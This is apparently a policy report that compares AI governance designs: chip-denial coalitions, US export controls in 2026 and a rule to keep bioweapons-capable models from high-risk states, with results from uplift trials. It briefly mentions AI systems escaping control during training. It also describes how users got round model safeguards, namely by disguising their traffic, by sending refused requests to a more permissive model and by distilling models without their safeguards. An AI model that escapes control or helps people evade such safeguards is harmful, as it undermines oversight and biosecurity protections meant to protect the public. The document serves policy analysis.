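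Finally, a system that registers chips, inspects training runs and tracks researchers could give governments dangerous power over their citizens. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a private company will probably build superintelligence, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict exports, and that narrow legal powers, openness and shared international control would limit abuse.

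Their comparison is persuasive only to those who already expect superintelligence soon. Anyone who thinks it distant or impossible will compare the agreement with ordinary life under existing law, and will see a large new surveillance system built against a speculative danger. The reply also deals mainly with power inside a country. Between countries, the draft would give the United States and China a joint veto over how everyone else develops AI, and the suggested safeguards do little for a government without a seat on the council.

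## Designing a coalition that denies advanced AI to non-democratic states

A coalition of democracies would let its members keep building advanced AI while they tried to stop their adversaries from catching up. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes the best-known version. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny both to adversaries. They would also adopt compatible safety rules, defend one another against hostile uses of AI, spread its economic benefits within the group and renounce AI-powered repression. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, so a company could train a model without the approval of foreign inspectors, which the MIRI draft would require.

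Amodei's company, Anthropic, competes with the Chinese developers that such a coalition would hold back, so it stands to gain from the policy he recommends. In the same essay, he calls for binding safety tests that would apply to Anthropic. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who had previously worked at OpenAI, and Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, each published an earlier proposal that uses control over chips in a similar way but would admit countries on different terms.

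### Why it could matter who leads

In his military argument, Amodei imagines advanced AI as a country of 100 million geniuses in a data centre. A government could assign 10 million each to military strategy, drone-making, weapons research and intelligence. If ideas and analysis are what limit military power, even a short lead in AI could become a large lead in weapons.

The argument is weaker where something other than AI limits military power. Drones still have to be built, and a country with mediocre AI and many factories might outproduce one with better designs. A state with a few hundred nuclear missiles can also deter a much stronger opponent, unless that opponent learns to find or disable them. Advanced AI might make that possible, but nobody knows how large a lead it would take.

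The second argument is that AI could make repression permanent. Dictators depend on soldiers, police and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. Amodei points out that a fully automated drone army could carry out illegal orders that trained people would be more likely to refuse. AI could also infer intimate details of every citizen's life from widely available information. A government with both would have much less to fear from mutiny or revolt, which have ended many dictatorships.

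Denying chips does less to prevent this second danger. A government can watch its own citizens with models far less capable than the best ones, and China already has capable models and makes some of its own chips. Monitoring a very large population would take many copies of a model, so a chip shortage might limit the scale of surveillance. But a coalition is better able to stop an authoritarian state from dominating other countries than to protect that state's own people.

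### Who may belong

A coalition can select members by their form of government, their alliances or their conduct. Amodei uses form of government and conduct. He would begin with "ideologically aligned democracies" and later admit other countries prepared to meet the coalition's standards. He doesn't define a democracy, which a treaty would have to do. If the members relied on a published index, a country could lose its access to chips because of one year's low score. They could vote instead, but they would be tempted to overlook the failings of useful allies.

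*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) bases membership mostly on conduct. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits widely, and preventing non-members from undercutting either effort. A central organisation would issue safety standards, which each member would write into its own law. Inspectors and other members would check compliance, and a state that fell short would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core because they control the supply chain, but O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies may join.

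*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would forbid members to export large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips to any state that an international AI agency had not found compliant with its safeguards. Eligibility would depend on a state's compliance, not on whether it was a democracy. Belfield nevertheless expects that the agency would probably consist of US allies without China, because of general antagonism, Chinese objections to the existing chip controls and Western fears of espionage.

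A test of states' conduct that covers only safety does little to prevent dominance, because an authoritarian government could regulate its laboratories perfectly and still use their products to dominate its neighbours. Such a test is better suited to preventing loss of control and misuse.

### What to deny, and how outsiders could earn it

Coalition members could withhold chipmaking equipment, finished chips, the use of chips over the internet, or the weights of trained models. Denying equipment works slowly but has the most lasting effect, because it keeps a country from making its own chips. Denying chips works sooner. Belfield notes that chips are hard to stockpile because each generation is out of date within a few years or even months, so a buyer that loses access soon falls behind.

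O'Keefe estimates that the United States and its democratic allies account for more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. Belfield finds that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, compared with 6 to 59 for each controlled item in nuclear exports. He would restrict only the most advanced chips, which make up less than 1% of high-end chips, so the agreement would not affect phones or ordinary computers.

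Remote access and model weights are harder to control because nothing physical has to cross a border. O'Keefe would consider extending export controls to large amounts of cloud computing and to the weights of models known to be very risky, and would require companies to guard their weights against theft. Neither step would help much if companies in member states published equally capable open-weight models.

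Amodei wants to steadily increase the benefits of membership and the disadvantages of exclusion, in the hope that the whole world eventually joins. O'Keefe thinks the offer has to be generous and could include subsidised access to models, computing capacity or cash. He also thinks the poorer countries receiving these benefits should help write the terms from the beginning, but sees a danger that a state could collect chips and model weights and then leave the agreement with them. Access over the internet avoids this problem because members can switch it off, but for the same reason a cautious government may not want its economy to depend on it.

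The United States has already bargained in this way with the United Arab Emirates. To get Nvidia chips, the Emirati company G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed equipment made by China's Huawei and partnered with Microsoft. The negotiations took months. The conditions concerned G42's ties to China, not how the Emirates, a federation of monarchies, is governed.

### How the Diffusion Framework sorted the world

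In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, his administration tried to replace such individual deals with a worldwide system. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion would have divided countries into three tiers, according to Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025). Eighteen allies in the first tier would have kept almost unrestricted access to American chips. The second tier covered most of the world, about 120 countries according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. Each could have imported roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, or twice as many if its government reached an agreement with Washington. Adversaries in the third tier, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, could have bought practically none.

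The cap would still have let a country in the second tier train a large model in 2025. Under the MIRI draft's assumptions, 50,000 H100 chips working together would take about 23 days to perform 10^26 operations, ten times the amount that triggers extra duties under the EU's AI Act. But the country would have fallen further behind each year as the biggest American clusters grew.

Companies had separate limits. A trusted provider such as Amazon or Microsoft could build data centres in most countries without individual licences if it kept at least half its computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one second-tier country. A company from a second-tier country could exceed that country's cap by accepting security checks and promising not to use the chips for abuses such as mass surveillance. The rule also restricted the export of closed model weights above a threshold that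 no model had yet reached. It exempted open weights, and the threshold would rise automatically as open models improved.

The tiers were based on alliance rather than democracy. The first tier contained America's closest intelligence partners, close NATO allies, and countries with important roles in the supply chain, such as Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. India and almost two dozen NATO members were in the second tier, which put many elected governments under the same national cap as the United Arab Emirates. The administration mainly worried that chips would leak to China, directly or through rented data centres, and a democracy with weak customs controls can leak as many as a dictatorship. A coalition of democracies would still need a second test for the risk of leaks.

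| Design | Test for membership | What outsiders lose | How an outsider gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition of democracies | Form of government, later conduct | Frontier chips and chipmaking equipment | By meeting the members' standards, including on repression |
| Chips for Peace | Conduct, possibly also democracy | Chips, perhaps cloud computing and risky weights | By accepting the three commitments |
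| Secure Chips Agreement | Conduct | Large quantities of the best chips | By satisfying an international agency |
| Diffusion Framework | Alliance and trust | Chips above a cap, or nearly all chips | By agreement with the US government |

Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against the framework, arguing that it would drive most of the world to Chinese suppliers. The Biden administration replied that China could not yet meet its own demand for chips, let alone export many. Some US partners also resented how the framework sorted countries. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally rescinded most of it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

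### American chip controls at the end of 2026

The November rule also restricted renting advanced chips to Chinese companies in other countries, which had generally been legal. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Existing data centres with such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

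"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800 (989 × 16), so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. On the same assumptions as before, these would reach 10^25 FLOP in about five months. The rule combines the performance of data centres that are linked and work as one, but a Chinese customer might still rent just under the limit at several unconnected sites.

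Morrison Foerster also describes new licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for US-owned buyers. The government again cited the risk of diversion, and it included Brazil even though Brazil is a democracy. The United States controls chips, equipment and large-scale rental more tightly than it did a year earlier, but the rule abolished the export category that the Diffusion Framework had created for model weights, which leaves no dedicated export control on them.

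Policy on direct sales to China has been less consistent. President Trump and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, arranged for the company to sell China its H200 chip, one generation behind its best, with the US government collecting a 25% tariff. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior commerce official, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). China was itself limiting imports. Washington had approved up to 100,000 chips for each buyer, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Nvidia stopped the sales in November, after Huang's departure (Technopolis News, 2026, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*).

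Congress is close to making part of the policy law. The House's final version of the annual defence bill includes the two bills that Amodei endorsed, the MATCH Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act, as well as the Chip Security Act. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) predicted that the defence bill would pass within days. OVERWATCH would block sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The package would also restrict exports of chipmaking equipment by companies like the Dutch firm ASML. Because the United States would be restricting a Dutch company's exports through its own law, the existing arrangement is far from a coalition whose members write the rules as equals.

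### How far denial has held China back

Evaluators usually measure the gap between American and Chinese AI by counting the months a Chinese model takes to match a score that a leading American model reached first. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) names Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as the leader in early December. The British testing institute's finding that open models trail by four to seven months in cyber capabilities is therefore a fair guide to China's lag in that field. MIRI similarly estimates that the nearest Chinese company is about six months behind.

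Both figures have weaknesses. Evaluators mostly compare released models, while the leading American laboratories have stronger models that they have not released. A Chinese company may do the same, as Alibaba did when it launched Qwen4-Max in November without publishing its weights. A model trained to imitate a stronger one can also do better on familiar tests than on unfamiliar work.

A simple model shows how large a lead chip denial could produce. Suppose that the leader has R times as much computing power as the follower. Suppose also that effective computing power, meaning hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, grows by a factor of g each year on both sides. The follower then reaches the leader's present level after L years, where

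L = ln R / ln g.

Epoch AI's shares of 72% for the United States and 10% for China give a computing-power ratio R of 7.2. If hardware grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the annual growth factor g is 7.5 and the lead L is almost exactly one year. Halving China's computing power would lengthen the lead by about four months. Epoch AI's median estimate implies that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's total, so stopping all smuggling from the outset would have added two to three months. The coalition would need about 420 times its rival's computing power to have the three-year lead in Amodei's comparison of Marines with medieval swordsmen.

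The formula assumes, not quite accurately, that both sides know the same algorithms and spend the same share of their chips on training. It also understates how valuable a short lead could be if AI speeds up research. If algorithms improved ninefold a year, the same advantage in chips would give a lead of under eight months, but the leader's models would be just as far ahead in ability. Still, the calculation suggests that export controls can secure a lead of months at fairly low cost, but a lead of years only at enormous cost.

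The measured gap is shorter than the formula predicts, and distillation is one possible reason. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Chinese officials defended it in July as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap is narrowing, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

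No public evidence settles how much distillation contributed. If the American official is right, tighter chip controls would do little about the main cause, and the coalition's companies would have to identify their customers and watch for suspicious patterns of requests. That would be difficult for services with hundreds of millions of users.

One company in a friendly country may have offered two ways around the controls, smuggling and remote rental. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes suspicions that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, sold Chinese companies remote access to American chips. US prosecutors are also investigating whether it helped smuggle Nvidia products to China. The company denies wrongdoing.

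On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites or apps. The draft would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that preventing misuse was one of its aims.

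The exemptions matter to a coalition because its power over undecided countries depends on their having no other source of advanced AI. A government in the old second tier that cannot buy enough American chips can still download a Chinese model a few months behind the frontier and run it on whatever hardware it has. China could withhold future models from such countries under its new rules, but the draft suggests it wants to keep supplying them.

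### What COCOM achieved

O'Keefe suggests that Chips for Peace could begin as a modern version of COCOM, the Western embargo committee that operated from about 1950 to 1994. COCOM had no founding treaty. Its members agreed by consensus on lists of goods, and each government enforced the lists through its own export laws. A new AI coalition could start the same way, without waiting for parliaments to ratify a treaty.

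COCOM also sorted countries by alliance rather than form of government, because its members' common interest was containing the Soviet Union. Portugal belonged while it was a dictatorship, and Greece remained a member under military rule. An AI coalition under military pressure would probably include some non-democratic states too, especially any with an important factory.

CoCom, the Western export-control group during the Cold War, relied on its member states for enforcement, which was a weakness. In the early 1980s, two companies from member states, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba and the Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg, supplied the Soviet Union with milling machines and controls for making quieter submarine propellers. The sale came to light only years later. Modern chips are smaller and easier to resell than milling machines, although a buyer needs thousands of them to train a frontier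 model.

The Soviet Union fell far behind in computing, but it is hard to say how much the embargo contributed, because central planning would probably have held the country back anyway. China is a harder target because it trades heavily with nearly every potential coalition member and has a large electronics industry. Members would lose more sales than COCOM's did and have more reason to cheat.

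### Dangers that cross the coalition's borders

Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, argues that the international half of Amodei's essay does not fit the essay's own account of the dangers. A pathogen made with AI would infect people regardless of their governments' alliances, and an AI system out of control would endanger members and non-members alike. Ryan shares Baker's concern about legitimacy and adds that verification has to reach the places where the risks are, which a closed group will struggle to do. He also notes that developing countries, whose hospitals and computer networks are among the most vulnerable, appear in the essay only as recipients of benefits.

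Ryan would start a process in the UN General Assembly on verifying frontier AI and give the power to restrict the most dangerous systems to a body with wider legitimacy. He acknowledges that this would be difficult, since negotiators spent years on an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention and the United States rejected the draft in 2001. He concludes that work on verification should begin early. Someone who expects dangerous AI within two or three years could conclude the opposite, that a universal body would come too late and a group of willing states should act now.

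The coalition's defenders can also argue that it would reduce these risks among its own members. Under Amodei's proposal, outside testers would examine powerful models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology, loss of control and automated AI research, and governments could block the release of those that failed. Because most leading developers are in likely member states, these rules would cover many of the most advanced models. But the rules mainly govern release, and a system could escape while its developer was still training it or using it internally. Amodei defers stricter measures until AI looks more like weaponisable nuclear material than like aircraft.

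Denying advanced AI to states outside the coalition delays their dangerous systems but doesn't make them safer. A Chinese laboratory that reaches the same capability six months later will do so without the coalition's tests, and perhaps in more of a hurry. This is a serious problem for anyone who fears losing control of AI, but less so for someone who mainly fears Chinese dominance.

### Whether exclusion feeds an arms race

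A state that expects the coalition to use AI for military superiority has a strong reason to race. It can invest heavily in its own chip industry, cut back on safety work and treat any pause as a trap. It could also turn to sabotage. Beijing denounced the three American bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, July 2026). In November, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the remote-access rule (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026).

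Belfield accepts that denial encourages smuggling, more efficient algorithms and a separate supply chain, but replies that existing export controls already do so. In 2024 he thought Chinese self-sufficiency was years if not decades away. Since then, James reports, Chinese chips have taken over much of the home market. This shows that Chinese buyers will accept domestic chips when foreign ones are scarce and politically risky, but not that the domestic chips are as good. Epoch AI's figure of 10% for China's share already includes domestic chips.

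A better defense of the coalition is that the race has already begun and a lead makes it safer. A developer six months ahead can spend five months on safety and still finish first, while one two weeks ahead cannot. But a lead helps only if developers use it for safety work. The leading American companies also compete with one another, and a large lead over China doesn't reduce that pressure. Common rules could slow them all equally, but Amodei's proposal does not oblige members to use any of their lead for safety. A drafter who accepts the argument should add that obligation to the text, for example by requiring longer testing whenever the nearest outsider is more than a few months behind.

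### When the danger comes from a member

The argument about permanent repression applies to democracies too, and Amodei does not deny it. He worries that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies. He proposes banning fully autonomous weapons in domestic use and giving courts or other overseers a way to switch them off elsewhere. He would also stop the government from buying citizens' data in bulk for analysis. Members of the coalition would need similar safeguards.

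Somebody would have to enforce these promises against the strongest member. Under Chips for Peace, the penalty is expulsion and the loss of chips. The coalition could impose this on a small member, but hardly on the United States, which designs most of the best chips and hosts most of the world's AI computing power. The other members have some leverage because America depends on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines, but several of them depend on America for their defence, which makes that leverage difficult to use. O'Keefe wants formal procedures to restrain powerful members from acting alone. A drafter could also require more votes for supply decisions than any one country and its closest dependants can cast together.

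O'Keefe also sees a problem with safety rules, because his design works best if private companies build frontier AI and governments regulate them in good faith. A government that saw AI as the key to military power might build its own systems or regulate a national champion leniently, and it would be reluctant to admit foreign inspectors. Good faith therefore becomes less likely as the military case for the coalition becomes more persuasive.

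### Why an outsider would accept inspection

The remaining objection is that the coalition could not inspect the laboratories it fears most. Its members would have to judge an excluded state's progress from spies, satellites and trade records. They might overestimate that progress and race when no rival was close, or underestimate it and lose their lead without knowing.

Belfield replies with an offer. His agreement would let a state that proved its compliance buy chips again, whereas the existing controls cut China off whatever it does. He concedes that such a system could look as unfair as the division between nuclear and non-nuclear powers, and that big buyers such as the Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent it. The offer also conflicts with Amodei's purpose, because the coalition would preserve its lead by denying China chips, which are the most valuable thing members could give it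 in return for inspection. Joining would also demand a lot of a one-party state, which would have to renounce kinds of surveillance and control that it may think essential to its survival.

The offer also loses value over time. O'Keefe writes that if China builds an independent chip industry, Chips for Peace would be "seriously weakened" unless it admitted China. Members therefore have a reason to bargain while they still control the supply. One possible compromise, based on an idea of Belfield's, is to sell chips with limited connections to one another to states that would not qualify for normal ones. Buyers could use them to run models for hospitals and businesses but would find it hard to link them into a cluster for frontier training. A government could still run surveillance systems on them, so the compromise suits a coalition that is more worried about rivals training frontier models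 than about how they use AI at home.

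## Designing a rule that keeps bioweapons-capable models from high-risk states

A rule that only denies bioweapons-capable models to a few high-risk states would let companies keep building frontier models and selling them to most of the world. A government that doubts superintelligence is coming, or that wants to keep trading with China, could still accept such a rule, because a pandemic would hurt almost everyone.

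Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made a well-known case for this kind of policy in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They compare dangerous AI to the materials for nuclear and chemical weapons, which rival powers have shared an interest in keeping from terrorists. Under the nonproliferation part of their plan, governments would track AI chips, companies would protect model weights from theft, and developers would build safeguards into the models. The plan targets "rogue actors" in general, so a drafter who wants a list of states has to decide which states belong on it and exactly what to deny them.

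### How developers decide that a model helps too much

Most leading developers have a written policy on when a model becomes too dangerous to release without extra protection. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) finds that these policies set largely the same criteria for a test. The model has to help non-experts reliably produce and deploy a weapon, and its instruction has to match an expert's and be materially better than what the public can already find.

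*CB Threat Models* summarises Anthropic's two thresholds. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. The second concerns novel weapons. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the first threshold, though it called the catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible" with safeguards in place. A rule about states should arguably use something closer to the second threshold, because a government can hire people who already know how to make known weapons, but most published tests measure how much a model helps novices.

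Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, defined "material" numerically. A gain counted only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least 10% of the scale, such as ten points out of a hundred. It also had to appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they improved an existing one. This standard is demanding enough that a model could help a good deal with one of these tasks and still pass.

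Companies mostly make these judgements themselves. *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, 2026) points out that no mandatory US federal framework requires developers to evaluate biological risk before a public release. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the largest models to assess serious risks, and Britain's testing institute examines models by agreement with their developers.

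When the tests are inconclusive, some companies treat the model as dangerous. Anthropic writes in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that its 2025 models were clearly unable to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research, but that it can no longer say this of its current models. It therefore launched Claude Fable 5 with tighter limits on biological questions. An agreement would need a common test and a common rule for inconclusive results. Otherwise one member could forbid a model that another member allowed its companies to publish.

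### What the uplift studies found

The largest recent study, published by Gupta and colleagues in July 2026, found no material uplift in biology. They recruited 527 non-experts across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios, including 139 in the biology groups. Each played a would-be attacker and wrote a plan using either a search engine or an unreleased frontier model. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. In biology, they rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's in 19% of the assisted plans, but the assisted plans were not materially better than those written with a search engine. Only the radiological scenario showed material uplift. Nobody carried out the plans, so the study measured how workable they looked on paper.

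Reflection AI, an American company, ran a much smaller trial on Beam, its first open-weight model. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 20 people took part, and Beam gave them no statistically significant advantage over Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open model that anyone could already use. A trial of 20 people can reliably detect only a very large effect. Comparing a new model with an existing open one is also a problem for a treaty. If every new open model improved a novice's chances by a fifth over the previous one, ten releases would multiply those chances about sixfold, though no single release would look dangerous. Drafters can avoid this by comparing every model with the same baseline, such as the internet without AI.

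Fewer researchers have tested whether AI helps people in an actual laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model making a virus. Half had only the internet, and the others could also use leading AI models with the safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

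So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. A standard power calculation suggests it had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if AI roughly tripled the success rate, to about 20%. There were signs of a smaller benefit. At 21 of 22 intermediate steps, a larger share of the AI group succeeded. A pooled analysis estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

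In November 2026, researchers from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the think tank RAND re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and notebooks. Many people had taken the result as proof that laboratory work depends on manual skill that a chatbot can't teach. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that bad advice from the chatbots was also to blame. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded. The notebooks showed that only 29 of the 56 went on to use the right materials and the right method. The success rate at the hands-on step could therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes involved. The 2025 result is therefore a poor guide to current models,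 although only a new trial could show how much they help.

AI already helps novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so a more skilled user might get more out of them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, similarly suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than complete beginners because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers.

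The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense cites trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they could use a frontier model. This appears to contradict Amazon's result, but the studies tested different models and may have defined improvement differently.

Earlier studies mostly found no evidence that AI models helped with biological attacks. In 2024 RAND reported on 15 teams that planned such attacks with or without the AI models of summer 2023, and found no significant difference. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), also published by RAND, argued that models could already guide motivated users. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that the lead author on a RAND report from August 2026 thinks AI has not yet crossed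 most of the dangerous thresholds. Two months later, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) warned biosecurity officials against relying on attackers' lack of laboratory experience.

### Turning the evidence into a threshold

Missile export controls are a model for a clear rule. Under the Missile Technology Control Regime of 1987, members almost always refuse to export a complete missile that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. An official can check both figures against the missile's specification sheet.

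An AI rule could also use two figures, one for the user's training and one for the size of the gain. For example, it could cover any model that, with its safeguards removed, helps people with a year of university biology complete an agreed set of safe laboratory tasks twice as often as similar people using only the internet. Testers have to remove the safeguards because anyone who downloads the weights can remove them too.

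Such a test would be slow and expensive. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, testers would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Easier tasks would need fewer people but would show less about the hard parts of making a weapon. Unlike a missile's range, the result also depends on who takes part and how well they use the model. Members would probably use quick computer tests to decide which models to treat as covered until a laboratory trial cleared them.

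Testers also have to decide whether to test a model alone or with the biological software it might be used with. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, warns that combining a general model with specialised biological software may create abilities that neither has alone. A model that passes on its own could therefore cross the threshold months later, when someone connects it to a new tool.

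### Which states would be on the list

The US State Department makes the most explicit public accusations, in its regular reports on whether other countries keep their arms control commitments. In the 2024 report, it assessed that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes. It also said that Iran had not abandoned its intention to research biological agents for offensive purposes, and that China had engaged in activities with potential weapons applications. All four countries belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and all four reject the accusations.

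A list limited to states assessed to have a bioweapons programme would therefore have two names, and a list that also included states under serious suspicion would have four. The standard of proof matters because these assessments are one state's claims about its rivals, based largely on secret intelligence. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US government said that Iraq had biological weapons, but inspectors later found none.

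Who keeps the list largely determines which states are on it. If the UN Security Council kept it, Russia and China could veto their own listing. A group of governments with frontier developers could act faster, but if it included China and worked by consensus, it would probably not list Russia either. It might agree on North Korea, since China has voted for UN sanctions on that country's nuclear programme. A group without China could list all four states but would have no influence over Chinese developers. As a compromise, an independent panel of scientists could publish its view of the evidence before the governments vote, which would at least embarrass them if they listed a state for purely political reasons.

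A listed state also needs a way to get off the list, or it has little reason to change. Libya is the most encouraging precedent. It renounced its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003 and admitted foreign inspectors, and in 2006 the United States removed it from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. It is harder to prove that a state has no biological weapons programme, because a small laboratory can do the work and the same equipment makes vaccines. Members of the agreement could ask a listed state for a full declaration of past work and several years of visits by foreign scientists to agreed sites. They could also let each listing expire after, say, three years unless they renewed it on current evidence. The MIRI draft has the opposite default.

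### What a state with trained scientists would gain

A state programme already has much of what a novice lacks. The Soviet programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom, according to Anthropic, thought they were doing basic or defensive work. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), RAND's August report divided potential attackers into six types. Cutting off information and materials may stop an individual with little training, but it mostly can't stop a state, which other countries have to deter instead. If that is right, denying models to a list of states targets the attackers that denial is least likely to stop.

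Even so, scientists working for states want these models. Anthropic's report of September 2026 describes five cases of researchers who got around its ban on access from their countries and used Claude for biology that could contribute to weapons. Most of the work had links to a state. In one case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a customer's entire grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox. In another, a researcher spent weeks planning bird flu experiments. However, safety filters blocked such work on the stronger models, and Anthropic estimates that the weaker ones gave mostly clerical help.

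Andrew Weber, a biosecurity expert who reviewed Anthropic's report before its release, called the cases state-sponsored, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic does not name the countries or allege that the scientists meant harm. In 30 days of use by institutions linked to adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The report is good evidence that a listed state's scientists would try to evade a ban. Neither it nor the trials on novices show how much AI would speed up a weapons programme.

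The larger danger may be a group that a listed state shelters or supplies. Such a group could be a few people with some university biology, the kind of users the research suggests AI helps most. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the early 1990s but failed to make an effective biological weapon, and better advice might have corrected some of its mistakes. The Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, warns that abilities once limited to state programmes are increasingly available to others.

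But a list of states gives only indirect protection against such groups. A government that wants to arm one can send it trained people or a finished weapon, and a group that can download a capable model doesn't need a government's help to get one. The list helps mainly when a state could get a model that the group could not get elsewhere. A drafter more worried about terrorists than about state programmes should require every member to keep these models from unvetted users everywhere, and treat the list as an extra precaution.

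### How a listed state could get a model

The most obvious way to get a restricted model is to buy access under a false identity. In Anthropic's first case, a platform serving dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, disguised its traffic as American. Anthropic banned the accounts and helped take down the network, but the operator was back within days. When Claude refused a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. A rule could therefore require all providers to verify customers who want advanced biological help, keep enough records to detect misuse, and tell one another about banned users.

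Filters on a model's answers help less when research has both good and bad uses. Anthropic's filters deliberately let through most of the toxin work in two other cases because the same research could lead to painkillers. The company concludes that it can safely offer its models' strongest biological abilities only to users it has vetted. Such vetting would burden honest scientists, especially those at small universities unfamiliar to the vetters. An agreement could reduce the harm inside listed states by letting hospitals and public health agencies use a model through a supervised service abroad.

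A state could also steal the weights, and no rule could then get them back. Members can set minimum security standards for any company that holds a covered model and require it to report a theft quickly, so that others can prepare.

Training its own frontier model is the slowest way for a high-risk state to get a bioweapons-capable model, and chip export controls make it slower. Russia, Iran and North Korea have no developer known to be near the frontier. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, is faster. Anthropic warns that its safeguards don't carry over to a distilled model, and that such a model may gain dangerous biological abilities even from exchanges about other subjects.

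The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *How to prevent AI-enabled bioterrorism* explains that specialised biology models need less computing power to train than general-purpose models because they learn from narrower data, so an ordinary compute threshold can miss them. President Biden's 2023 order on AI tried to allow for this by setting the reporting threshold for biological models at 10^23 FLOP, a thousand times lower than for other models. Any government could afford the small cluster needed to train a model at that threshold within a few months.

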